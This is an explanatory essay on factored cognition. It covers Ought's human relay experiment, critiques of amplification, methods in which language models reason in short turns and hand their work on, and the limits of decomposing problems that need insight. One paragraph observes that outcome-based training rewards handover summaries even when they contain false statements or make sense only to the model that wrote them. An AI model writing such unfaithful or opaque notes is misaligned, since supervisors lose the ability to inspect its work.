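A problem can be divided by time as well as by content. One worker starts on it, stops after a few minutes and leaves notes for a second worker, who has never seen the problem and gets the same amount of time. Nobody has to split the problem in advance, but each worker has to leave notes that a newcomer can quickly understand and continue from.

In 2017, after reading Paul Christiano's posts on amplification, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed a game in which players solve a problem in ten-minute turns. The first player receives the problem by email and has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will receive. This continues until someone has the answer. His example was the Project Euler problem of finding the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes, including itself. He was 75 per cent confident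 that he could solve it in five hours, but he didn't expect to get far in ten minutes.

Shlegeris imagined that players would keep a list of tasks at the top of the email. A first player who thought of three approaches might leave four tasks: one to investigate each approach, and a fourth to read the write-ups and choose between them. He thought the difficulty would depend heavily on the length of a turn, since ten-second turns seemed impossible to him and two-week turns seemed fairly easy.

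### The relay experiment

Ben Goldhaber, with help from Owain Evans and the rest of Ought, ran the game from September to November 2018. Goldhaber and Evans published an account of it in 2020. Players shared a Google document for notes and an editor for code. The first player received only a Project Euler problem, and each later player took over the notes and the code for ten minutes. A relay ended when a player computed an answer that the Project Euler website accepted.

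In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems and put in 48 hours of work, or 288 turns. They solved four problems.

Solving four out of 40 problems is a better result than it sounds, because some of the unsolved problems would probably have remained unsolved after the same amount of solo work. The 288 turns averaged 72 minutes per problem, which is within Goldhaber and Evans's estimate of 20 to 90 minutes for one player alone. The turns were also spread very unevenly. Fifteen problems never got past a fifth player, so they received at most 50 minutes of work, while one problem took up 41 turns.

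The total is harder to explain away, because even at 90 minutes per problem, 48 hours of solo work would have produced 32 solutions. The relays were therefore perhaps one-eighth as productive. This figure is crude because it leaves out progress on unfinished problems and assumes that every volunteer was as good as the player behind the estimate.

Goldhaber and Evans describe four of the relays in some detail. The times below assume that every turn lasted the full ten minutes.

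| Problem | Turns | Relay time | Estimated solo time for problems in the set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 min | 20–90 min | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 h 10 min | 20–90 min | Unsolved, with good progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 h 10 min | 20–90 min | Wrong by about 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 h 50 min | 20–90 min | Unsolved |

The third result counts as a failure only because of final-answer grading. The problem requires an area to eight decimal places, and the players' answer was off by one in the last place, so they had evidently found a method that works.

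### Where the turns went

One player later wrote that he had sometimes opened a ten-page document listing everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading it took his whole turn, leaving no time to rewrite it for the next person. If a player reads a page a minute and the notes grow by half a page per turn, the twenty-first player will spend the whole turn reading.

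The players noticed this and started marking their notes with square brackets and strikethroughs so that newcomers could see what to skip. In a relay on a problem about prime numbers in geometric sequences, some players spent their turns tidying the document and writing out next steps. On at least one problem, the group considered setting aside some turns only for organising the notes. This seems sensible, but it uses up turns, and a player with only ten minutes has to understand the notes before shortening them.

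The 41-turn relay failed at least partly because of one faulty line of code. The problem asks how many numbers below 10⁴⁰ contain all ten digits and have neighbouring digits that always differ by 1. The players' program marked the digits a number had used so far, but the faulty line left the first digit unmarked. Goldhaber and Evans think the program was too long and the problem too complicated for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes.

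A good local check would probably have found it. With the first digit unmarked, the program misses every number whose first digit doesn't appear again, such as 9876543210. That is the only ten-digit number that qualifies, so a player who ran the program on ten-digit numbers alone should have seen a count of 0 instead of 1. The test takes a minute or two and doesn't require reading the code. But a player has to think of running it, and one who has just inherited a long program is more likely to continue writing it than to question what is already there.

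The relays went best when a player started with a clear next step. The player who described the ten-page documents recalled a problem about primes that needed a fast primality test, which is code that decides whether a number is prime. He could write one in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. An earlier player had found this subquestion while working on the problem, and it was self-contained in the strict sense. The player who recalled the problem added that such steps weren't always available, since finding a bug often requires knowing both the problem and the program.

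The mathematics of Prize Strings, which took three turns, also makes it easy to hand over. The task is to count the 30-day attendance records that earn a prize, which a pupil forfeits by being late more than once or absent three days in a row. A program can count the records day by day while keeping only six numbers, one for each combination of times late so far (0 or 1) and absences in a row up to that day (0, 1 or 2). A newcomer who knows what the six numbers mean can continue from any day without knowing how the earlier work was done.

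### Two readings of the result

Goldhaber and Evans conclude that inexperienced players are probably less efficient at these problems in a relay than alone. They say "probably" because they ran no controlled comparison, and they think players might improve with practice. When a reader asked what the experiment had shown about factored cognition, Goldhaber answered that it hadn't been very informative. The groups found the problems hard, but he couldn't tell whether the difficulty came from the problems, the teams or the software.

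John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, took the result much more seriously in 2022. He thought anyone who had worked in a company should have expected it, because people are bad at factoring problems. His broader criticism was of amplification, whose tree of workers he compared to an infinite bureaucracy. Its defenders reply that real bureaucracies suffer from office politics, while the workers in the tree would all be trying to help. Wentworth argues that most people in real bureaucracies are also trying to help, and that the organisations still perform badly because communication between their parts is difficult and few people are good at arranging it.

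Wentworth supports this with cases in which two people each hold half of the necessary knowledge. A product designer who can't write code works with an engineer who doesn't quite know what the designer wants, and in Wentworth's experience a designer who can code does far better than the pair. He says much the same about business owners and the lawyers who draft their contracts. Companies have long had strong reasons to solve this problem, so the lack of a general solution is evidence that it is hard. Wentworth also worries that if workers pass the answers they find most convincing up a tree, a very large tree will select for persuasive answers, whether or not they are correct.

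Wentworth presented all this as a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered views were usually kinder. Among several objections from readers, Wei Dai pointed out that economists attribute most organisational inefficiency to people having different interests, a problem that copies of one worker would not have. Wentworth replied that he had worked in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

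Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, raised the objection most relevant to the relay. Teaching a working method to a thousand people takes a thousand times the effort of teaching it to one, but a thousand copies of a model need to learn it only once. Developers could therefore use a far more elaborate method than would be practical for any company. Wentworth accepted this point and said that testing it should be a high priority if so much depended on it.

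The relay supports Wentworth less than he suggests. He repeats a participant's story that the shared notes were mostly useless until one person, usually the same one, ignored them and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Before anyone played, Shah had suggested that a fifth player might ignore the first four. But the volunteers solved only four problems, and on Prize Strings they built on each other's work, so at most three relays can have ended that way. Any that did are also weak evidence about decomposition, since one person could solve the problem in a single short turn.

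Two features of the design weaken both readings. The experiment had no solo baseline, only an estimate of how long a player would take alone, so nobody knows how many of the 36 unsolved problems the same volunteers would have failed working alone. The relay was also a chain, whereas factored cognition calls for a tree, in which each worker receives one subquestion and no history. Each relay player inherited the whole history, and much of what went wrong, including the ten-page documents, comes from this accumulation. In 2019, Ought moved on to software called Mosaic, in which users see only their own part of a tree.

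A tree might not have done better. It spares players from reading earlier players' work, but it requires someone to write self-contained subquestions, which the relay players managed only occasionally. In a chain, a player who can't find a good split can still continue working on the problem.

### Models that hand over to themselves

Language models have a similar reading problem because they write each new token using attention, a calculation that relates it to every earlier token. A solution of L tokens therefore takes about L²/2 comparisons, and doubling its length quadruples the work. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having the model work in short turns, each handing its work on to the next. In probability, a "Markovian" process is one whose next step depends only on its present state.

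In Delethink, the model reads the question and writes up to 8,000 tokens. If it hasn't finished, a program erases everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning (in case they contain a plan), and the last 4,000 tokens. The model then writes up to 4,000 more. With a limit of five turns, it can write 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens in total, but each time it resumes, it sees little more than 4,000 tokens of its past work.

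The method worked quite well on models that had not been trained for it. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved by three sizes of R1-Distill, a family of open reasoning models from DeepSeek.

| Parameters | AIME 2024, full context | AIME 2024, short turns | AIME 2025, full context | AIME 2025, short turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3 | 37.2 | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| 7 billion | 54.4 | 64.1 | 40.5 | 47.1 |
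| 14 billion | 68.9 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 52.5 |

Part of the gain may come from longer thinking, since it would be surprising if forgetting itself made a model better at mathematics. The comparison lets each method use extra tokens in its own way, and Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that a model that sees only a short text stops less readily because it behaves as if it had plenty of room left. But extra length alone doesn't seem to be enough. When they kept the whole transcript and pushed the models to continue each time they tried to finish, the two smaller models did worse than when they were allowed to stop.

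Aghajohari and colleagues then trained the smallest model by reinforcement learning, once with short turns and once with full context, allowing 24,000 tokens each time. The version trained with short turns scored higher on both AIME contests and on another competition. It also continued to improve when they let it write far more than it had in training. It solved some AIME 2025 problems only after as many as 140,000 tokens, or about 34 turns, which is not many fewer than in the relay the volunteers failed at. After a little more training with a limit of 96,000 tokens, the model solved 49 per cent of AIME 2024 and used an average of 36,000 tokens per solution.

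Short turns save a lot of computation on long solutions. At 96,000 tokens, full context requires about 96,000²/2 = 4.6 billion attention comparisons. The relay takes 23 turns of at most 8,000²/2 = 32 million each, or about 0.7 billion. The overall saving is smaller because attention is only part of the work and the model must reprocess the carried-over tokens each turn. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with solutions averaging about 94,000 tokens would take 7 months with short turns on one H100 AI processor, compared with 27 months with full context. Below roughly 30,000 tokens, their method requires slightly more arithmetic than full context, but it can still run faster because it uses less memory.

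### Handing over a summary

Delethink passes the end of the model's working to the next turn. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *InftyThink*, instead have the model summarise its progress after each stretch of reasoning, and start the next turn from the question and the latest summary. To teach this, they cut long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 into stretches of up to 4,000 tokens, had another model write the summaries, and trained several models to imitate the result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 44.0 per cent of AIME 2024 after this training, compared with 32.9 per cent after training on the uncut solutions.

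*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds reinforcement learning, so that the model also learns when to stop for a summary and what to put in it. The table compares this with reinforcement learning on full context. Scores are percentages of problems solved, averaged over 32 attempts, and times are average seconds per solution.

| Model and contest | Score, full context | Score, summaries | Time, full context | Time, summaries |
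|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 38.8 | 50.9 | 175 | 103 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 31.0 | 35.8 | 169 | 114 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 50.3 | 52.3 | 571 | 319 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 38.3 | 39.5 | 734 | 349 |

The summaries saved time even though the models that used them wrote more tokens. They improved accuracy much less for the larger model, by only one or two points, which is less than one problem on a contest of 30. In the earlier *InftyThink* results, larger models also gained less from summaries on the easier MATH problems, where the two largest did slightly worse with summaries than without. For stronger models, it is safer to conclude that handing a problem on reduces accuracy only slightly than that it improves it.

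### How much has to stay in view

These results give a rough idea of how much of a solution a worker must see at once, which the human relay left open. For small models on AIME problems, the question and a few thousand tokens are enough. When Aghajohari and colleagues kept the 8,000-token turns but cut the carry-over from 7,000 tokens to 1,000, the untrained R1-Distill models did about as well as before. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, got worse with a smaller carry-over, possibly because its developers had trained it to work with much longer texts.

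Making the turns too short caused problems. For the smallest model, turns of 4,000 tokens worked nearly as well as turns of 8,000, but with 2,000 the untrained models almost never finished within the total limit. They kept reasoning without reaching a conclusion. Training helped even at this length, though scores stayed below those for longer turns. The minimum length seems less strict with summaries. When Yan and colleagues cut the training solutions for Qwen2.5-Math-7B into stretches of only 2,000 tokens, the model still beat its full-context version on AIME 2024.

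Mathematics may require the solver to remember less than other tasks do. Aghajohari and colleagues chose crosswords as a task likely to break their method, because the solver has to remember every word already in the grid. Two larger models did roughly as well with short turns as with full context on 7 × 7 grids, but worse on 14 × 14 grids. A mathematician who has proved that n + 10 divides 900 can keep that one-line result and forget the proof. A half-filled crossword can't be shortened like that, since any of its letters may matter later.

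The limits in these experiments are also looser than Ought's. A carry-over of 4,000 tokens is some 16,000 characters, at about four characters per token, which is 40 times the 400 that Ought once allowed its volunteers to read. And the model sees the original question in every turn. The experiments therefore show that a solver can forget most of its own working and still solve a problem, but not that workers who have never seen the problem could solve it between them.

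### Practice at handing over

The volunteers took fewer than three turns each on average, while Aghajohari and colleagues' model made about a million attempts at problems during its main training run (a thousand steps of 1,024 attempts each). When an attempt succeeded, the training rewarded what the model had written in every turn, including early turns that didn't contain the answer. A volunteer who left excellent notes would probably never have learned that they helped a player three turns later.

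The model also writes for a reader exactly like itself. *InftyThink+* tests how much this matters by replacing the solver's own summaries with another model's. Before reinforcement learning, the replacements raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 29.5 to 32.4 per cent, so it wasn't yet good at writing notes for itself. After reinforcement learning, they lowered its score from 50.9 to 48.4 per cent. Each difference is about one problem out of 30, but results on two other contests show the same pattern.

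Yan and colleagues also tried the opposite exchange. They gave the trained model's summaries to the original R1-Distill model, which had not been trained to use them, and it did noticeably worse than the trained model. Working from someone else's notes is apparently a skill too, one the volunteers had to learn during the experiment. Timing mattered a little, with the trained model's score falling by 2.5 points when the researchers forced it to summarise after a fixed 5,000 tokens instead of at a point the model selected.

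Models that were not trained to hand a problem on had mixed results. In the *InftyThink* experiments, a model trained only in ordinary long reasoning scored 24.8 per cent on AIME 2024. When a program stopped it every 4,000 tokens and had it continue from a summary, it scored between 20.5 and 26.9 per cent, depending on which model wrote the summary. On MATH and on a set of graduate-level science questions, it did worse with every summariser. Delethink probably works better on models without such training because the model only has to continue its own unfinished text, without selecting what the next turn needs.

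This evidence favours Goldhaber and Evans on one point, that practice can make a chain of short turns work on problems that take many turns. It also fits Shah's argument that a working method is worth teaching when one model can use it in every turn. It doesn't answer Wentworth's main objection, about splitting a problem between workers who know different parts of it, because nobody in these relays had to write a question for someone who couldn't see the problem.

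The training also does little to help a supervisor who wants to inspect the work at each handover. It rewards a correct final answer and, in some runs, using fewer turns. A summary that helps the model reach the right answer earns the full reward even if it contains a false statement or makes sense only to the model that wrote it.

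## Problems whose difficulty lies in finding the idea

Every method described so far gives a worker something definite to do, such as answering a subquestion, checking a step or continuing someone's notes. But in some problems nearly all the difficulty lies in finding the key idea, and until somebody has it, nobody on the team knows what would be worth doing. It is unclear what splitting the work can contribute before that point.

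### A street and a chessboard

In one puzzle, the houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, and the house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. The task is to find n and x, given that the street has from 50 to 500 houses. The forum post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* retells, from Wikipedia, how Srinivasa Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that he knew at once the answer was a continued fraction, and then only asked himself which one.

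A slower solver can write the condition as x(x − 1)/2 = n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2, which simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2. There are 451 possible values of n, and 451 workers can test one each without knowing that the question is about a street. The worker with n = 100 gets 5,050, which isn't a square. The worker with n = 288 gets 41,616, which is 204², so the street has 288 houses and x is 204.

The continued fraction comes from multiplying the equation by 8 and adding 1 to both sides. The result can be written as (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1, so (2n + 1)/(2x) must be very close to √2. The continued fraction for √2 is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)), and cutting it off at successive points gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, describes a street. The last one listed has 2n + 1 = 577 and 2x = 408, so the answer to the puzzle is n = 288 and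 x = 204.

Grading only the final answer can't distinguish the 451 tests from the continued fraction, since both give 288 and 204. An experimenter could distinguish them by asking about longer streets. The tenth-shortest street that works has 11,309,768 houses, and the twentieth has about 500 trillion. Testing one value at a time soon becomes impractical, while the continued fraction needs only a few more lines.

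The chessboard puzzle is harder to split into subtasks. The solver removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible.

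A team that doesn't think of colours might split the problem by where each domino goes. The number of cases grows very quickly, because a partial covering can look fine until only a few squares remain. For scale, the undamaged board has nearly 13 million complete coverings.

Going row by row works much better. Once a row is full, the rest of the board depends only on which of the eight squares in the next row are already covered by a vertical domino. There are at most 2⁸ = 256 patterns. Each pattern can go to one worker, who counts the ways of filling the next row. With seven boundaries between rows, that makes at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 small counts. The total is zero, so the team also proves that no covering exists, without anyone noticing the colours.

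An even smaller record is enough to show that no tiling exists. The top row has seven squares and each horizontal domino covers two of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. These leave an odd number of that row's eight squares uncovered, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the third row, and so on across all seven boundaries between rows. The sum of seven odd numbers is odd, so the total number of vertical dominoes is odd. The same argument with columns shows that the number of horizontal dominoes is also odd. The total number of dominoes would therefore be even, but a tiling needs 31.

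Each step in that proof is trivial, and a worker has to pass on only the word "odd". The hard part was thinking to keep only that word. The choice of split also determines how well the method scales to larger boards. On a board 20 squares wide, the row-by-row count involves over a million patterns, while the arguments from colour and from odd numbers hardly change.

### What a signal is worth

Suppose a solution takes d steps, with b options at each. If nothing shows whether a choice was right until the end, the solver may have to try all bᵈ paths. If a reliable signal shows this after each step, the solver needs at most b trials per step, or b·d in total. For example, a combination lock with six dials of ten digits each can take a million attempts to open, but it takes at most 60 if each dial clicks at the right digit.

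Global search means looking for a solution when nothing in a partial attempt shows whether it is on the right path. Decomposition can divide a global search among workers, but it doesn't reduce the number of possibilities they have to check. In Ought's thought experiment, each worker delegates to 100 copies, so three rounds of delegation provide a million workers, one for each combination of a six-dial lock. A twelve-dial lock needs a trillion workers, which takes six rounds.

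The step checkers described earlier mainly test whether a step is valid, not whether it helps. The unhelpful substitutions in tan 100° + 4 sin 100° are all valid, and so is nearly every domino placement on the damaged chessboard. If five of the ten options at each of the six steps are valid, a perfect validity check reduces the million paths to 5⁶ = 15,625. A perfect signal about which step helps would reduce the work to 60 trials.

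Even a rough signal about which options help can greatly reduce the search. If it narrows ten options to two at each of six steps and never rules out the right one, the solver has to judge at most 10 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) = 630 options. But if it rules out the right option a tenth of the time at each step, the solver keeps the right path through all six steps only about 53 per cent of the time.

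### Splits that give the idea away

The chessboard puzzle can be split into three subquestions: how many white squares are left, how many black squares are left, and how many of each a domino covers. A child could answer all three, and a team of bounded workers given this list would solve the puzzle every time. But the person who wrote the list had already had the insight and put it into the questions, so an experimenter would be wrong to conclude from this success that decomposition can handle problems that need insight.

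The same bias affects any test in which someone who knows the solution writes the split. In the AIME problem about n + 10, any subquestion that mentions n³ + 1000 gives away the key idea. Zhou and colleagues' hand-written decompositions for GSM8K had the same weakness, and it matters much more for competition problems. An experimenter could ask someone who has not seen a solution to write the split, or give the solo baseline the same subquestions so that the comparison at least measures what dividing the work adds beyond the hints.

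*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much a hint must contain before it works. It sorts the 30 problems of AIME 2024 into four tiers by how well a range of models did on them. The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts, in per cent. The model s1.1 is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct further trained on about 1,000 long solutions, and STILL-3 can run code while it reasons.

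| Tier | Problems | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | STILL-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 71.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 10 | 13.8 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 97.5 |
| Hard | 12 | 1.0 | 31.3 | 78.1 | 72.9 |
| Extremely hard | 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 25.0 |

Training the Qwen model on 20,000 solutions instead of 1,000 raised its accuracy on the hard tier from 28 to 49 per cent but left it at zero on the extremely hard tier. The zero is partly a result of the sorting, since the researchers put problems in that tier because models had failed them. Their case studies are more informative about why models fail these problems.

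Failures in the hard tier look like the accumulating errors described earlier. Sun and colleagues wrote four subquestions for one geometry problem and multiplied each model's accuracies on them. For three models, the products were 19, 33 and 88 per cent, and the accuracies on the whole problem were 12.5, 37.5 and 75 per cent. Each product differs from the matching accuracy by no more than one attempt out of eight. Checking each step should help a good deal with a problem like this.

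In one of the extremely hard problems, each vertex of a regular octagon is red or blue at random, and the task is to find the chance that some rotation moves every blue vertex to a position that was red. The simplest solution splits the colourings by their number of blue vertices. With five or more, there aren't enough red positions. With three or fewer, some rotation always works, because three blue vertices rule out at most seven of the eight rotations. That gives 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 = 93 good colourings. Of the 70 colourings with four blue vertices, 22 work, so the chance is (93 + 22)/256 = 115/256.

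DeepSeek-R1 split the problem by angle of rotation instead. The cases then overlap, and correcting for the overlaps takes more calculation than the model could manage. It answered 41/256. Advice to choose the split with the least calculation didn't help, and neither did a warning against counting by rotation. The model succeeded only when the researchers told it to split by the configuration of blue vertices. While working on the full problem, it had counted only 10 good colourings with four blue vertices, but it correctly counted 22 when the researchers asked about that case separately.

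Another problem is to count the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides or diagonals of a regular 12-sided polygon. By symmetry, the lines form two kinds of grid, each repeated three times. R1 failed even when the prompt described the symmetry and explained that the answer was three times the total for one grid of each kind. But when the researchers described each grid as a separate puzzle, without mentioning the polygon, R1 correctly counted 51 rectangles in one and 54 in the other, which gives the answer, 3 × (51 + 54) = 315.

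Two isolated workers, with someone to add their results, could therefore solve a problem that the same model could not solve whole, even with strong hints. Taken alone, this result strongly supports decomposition, since seeing the whole problem evidently made it harder for R1. But the two grids came from human solutions. R1 sometimes found one of the grids by itself but never came close to the other.

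Leading models of 2026 no longer have much trouble with AIME. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Claude Opus 4.8 with 100 per cent on AIME 2026. Such a score doesn't necessarily mean that newer models choose better splits. The octagon has only 256 colourings and 8 rotations, so a model can also get the right answer by checking all 2,048 combinations.

### Could a tree of small workers match Ramanujan?

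The forum post about Ramanujan uses him to question the strongest version of factored cognition, HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), which is Paul Christiano's idealised version of the tree in Ought's thought experiment. The post's author doubts that written breakdowns of reasoning could reproduce the intuitions behind Ramanujan's results. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and the author knows of no mathematician since who has reasoned in his style. The author accepts that explicit reasoning can verify such results, because later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them.

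In his posts on what he calls universality, Christiano wants the tree to "epistemically dominate" other computations, which roughly means that we should trust the tree's answers over a computation's, even after taking account of everything the computation knows. This is somewhat different from the claim that the argument above seems to refute, because the tree doesn't have to come up with continued fractions unaided. If an AI theorem prover reasons as Ramanujan did, the tree has to understand that prover well enough to know what it knows. Christiano also assumes that this takes fairly little extra computation. If a tree with budget N could simulate the computation, then a tree with budget kN should be able to dominate it, for some small factor k.

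In a reply in the comments, Wei Dai guesses that the tree would have to reverse-engineer the prover, work out why it succeeds and then reproduce the same kind of reasoning. He finds this plausible but sees no reason why it should be quick. The tree might have to disentangle opaque algorithms or develop new theory to explain them, and the number of steps this takes could grow much faster than N. If N is a million steps and k is 10, the tree needs ten million steps under linear growth, but a trillion if the number grows with the square of N.

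A weaker version, also suggested in the comments, has the tree reject any computation it can't understand within its budget. A supervisor might accept this for safety, but would have to discard the prover that reasons like Ramanujan and all the results that made it valuable.

For many mathematics problems, a supervisor only needs to verify the answer. Anyone can check that 204² equals 288 × 289/2 without knowing how Ramanujan found it. But verification can require new ideas too. According to the passage quoted in the post, researchers were still finding in 2011 and 2012 that brief remarks in Ramanujan's writings were deep results in number theory. A supervisor given thousands of true statements without proofs would need years to verify them.

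The street puzzle is weaker evidence against the tree than the story suggests. The route to the continued fraction uses only standard algebra and a well-known fact about √2, so a patient worker with a good textbook could find it. Ramanujan was remarkable for seeing it at once, but the tree can take longer.

### Proposing ideas in parallel

Defenders of decomposition can reply that thousands of workers can each propose an idea and others can test the proposals and keep the promising ones, so no single worker has to be inspired. If each worker independently has probability q of finding the key idea, the chance that at least one of m workers finds it is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. For 3,000 workers, that chance is about 95 per cent if q is one in a thousand, but only about three in a million if q is one in a billion.

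Copies of one model are far from independent, so 3,000 of them may produce only a few dozen different ideas. Also, if 3 of 3,000 proposals are good and the filter wrongly passes 1 per cent of the bad ones, about 30 bad ideas will remain alongside the good ones. This hardly matters for the chessboard problem, where someone can turn "count the colours" into a proof in a minute, but it matters much more when an idea takes a week to develop before it shows any promise.

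The AIME case studies suggest that models can fail at filtering even when they propose the right idea. When Sun and colleagues asked R1 only to list ways of splitting the octagon problem, its list included the number of blue vertices. When they asked which property would simplify the calculation most, it chose one based on rotations. In a problem about where two zigzag curves cross, R1 multiplied 16 segments by 24 to get 384, one less than the correct answer of 385, but rejected the number as impossibly large in all five runs with that prompt.

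A team could avoid some of these mistakes by having workers try each idea for a while before anyone judges it. This takes more work, but it could have led to a solution to the octagon problem, where R1 was able to answer the necessary smaller questions correctly once someone asked them.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar problem

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) was designed to separate the need for a new idea from other sources of difficulty. It uses 40 templates to generate practice problems and matching test problems, which differ from the practice problems in three ways.

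| Kind of generalisation | Practice problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count rectangles in an octagon | Count rectangles in a 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional | Find the highest common factor of two integers; find the roots of a cubic | Find the highest common factor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count five-letter words made from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count n-letter words made from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c |

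Exploratory problems use the same method on a larger case, and compositional problems combine two methods. Transformative problems need a method the practice problems don't cover. In the practice problem about words, a solver can go through each possible number of c's. In the test problem, it is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

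Another transformative problem is to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 after practising on polynomials with fractions as roots. The practised method is to list the possible fractions and test each one, but none is a root of this equation. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic in t⁵. Solving it gives x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), or about 0.196. Each test of a fraction is valid, checkable work, but it doesn't help the solver find the substitution.

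Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 practice problems at a time. Exploratory generalisation was often good but varied widely by subject, with accuracy rising by 53 points on harder logic puzzles and only 8 on harder geometry problems. On the compositional tests, the model often scored above 69 per cent on each skill separately, but it usually improved little or not at all on problems that combined them. Accuracy on transformative problems usually stayed near zero. In one case, the untrained model had scored 70 per cent, and training on the familiar method lowered its score by 30 points.

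The failure on compositional problems was probably a failure of decomposition, because a model that has both skills should be able to solve the combined problem if someone shows it where to use each. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports much better results on a programming task about simulating bouncing balls, where a small model solved 60 to 70 per cent of new combinations after training. The paper attributes this to the structure of the task, since a programmer can often join two pieces of code without inventing anything. Accuracy on transformative problems remained near zero there as well.

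More attempts didn't always help. Sun and colleagues gave leading models of early 2025 up to 32 attempts at each of a set of problems about distributing letters. On easy versions, the chance of at least one right answer approached 100 per cent, but at the sixth level of difficulty it was zero. One of those problems needs only 36 intermediate results if the solver organises the count well, much as the chessboard needs only 256 patterns per row. Parallel attempts are of little use if none of them organises the count this way.

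*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports less bleak results for small models. Of 100 transformative problems, a base model with 7 billion parameters could already solve 42, while no version of the model could solve 34. Whether a problem is transformative evidently depends on what a model has seen before, since a substitution that is new to one model may be routine for a model trained differently.

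*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) trained two copies of another 7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 correct solutions each, one on solutions that used varied strategies and the other on solutions that used similar ones. Both copies then had the same reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts at each held-out problem, the copy trained on varied strategies solved 45.4 per cent of the problems and the other solved 39.4 per cent. These scores aren't comparable with the near-zero results of 2025, because the later training included problems of the same unfamiliar kinds. But the difference between the copies supports the idea of parallel proposals, provided the proposers have learned to approach problems differently from one another.

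### Problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad

In the last problem of the 2025 IMO, Matilda places non-overlapping rectangular tiles of any size on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. The task is to find the smallest number of tiles she needs.

Only six of about 600 contestants solved Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Vibe Reasoning*. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved the other five problems, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. OpenAI's model had two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that produced formally verified proofs for the same five problems and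 also failed the sixth. Epoch AI warned in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* against reading much into these failures, since failing such a "brutal" problem only ruled out extremely rapid progress.

The obvious arrangement leaves the squares on a diagonal uncovered and takes 2n − 2 tiles on an n × n grid, or 4,048 here. GPT-5 gave this answer when Wu and colleagues asked it without guidance, but the correct answer is 2,112.

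An attempt printed in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) earned 0 of 7 points after making a related mistake in its opening lines. The mistake is the claim that the columns of any arrangement can be reordered until the uncovered squares lie on the diagonal, with the tiles moving along with their columns. But a tile that covers columns 3 to 5 is split if column 4 moves elsewhere. The answer would still be wrong even if every later step were sound for the diagonal.

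*QED-Nano* (2026) reports another score of zero, for a small model trained to write proofs. The model correctly restated the problem in terms of permutations, which here list the column of the uncovered square in each row, but got nothing else right. The human grader considered the restatement too trivial for even one point.

Small cases are misleading here, though they often suggest the key idea. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 find the exact minimum by computer for grids of width 2 to 8, and GPT-5 got 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11. It then proposed (3n − 1)/2, rounded down, which fits all seven numbers and would give 3,037 tiles for the full grid. The correct formula, n + 2√n − 3 rounded up, also fits all seven. The formulas first differ at width 9, where the minimum is 12 and GPT-5's formula gives 13. Checking every arrangement soon becomes impossible, since a grid of width 16 has 16! (about 21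 trillion) ways to place the uncovered squares.

The researchers then pointed out that 2025 is 45² and told GPT-5 to look at widths 4, 9, 16 and 25. The model found a regular pattern of blocks in the best arrangements and derived the formula, which gives 2,025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt seems specific to the problem, but argue that good solvers generally check special numbers such as squares. They do, but they also have dozens of other general habits. The researchers picked the one that worked, and presumably knew it would because the solution had been public for months.

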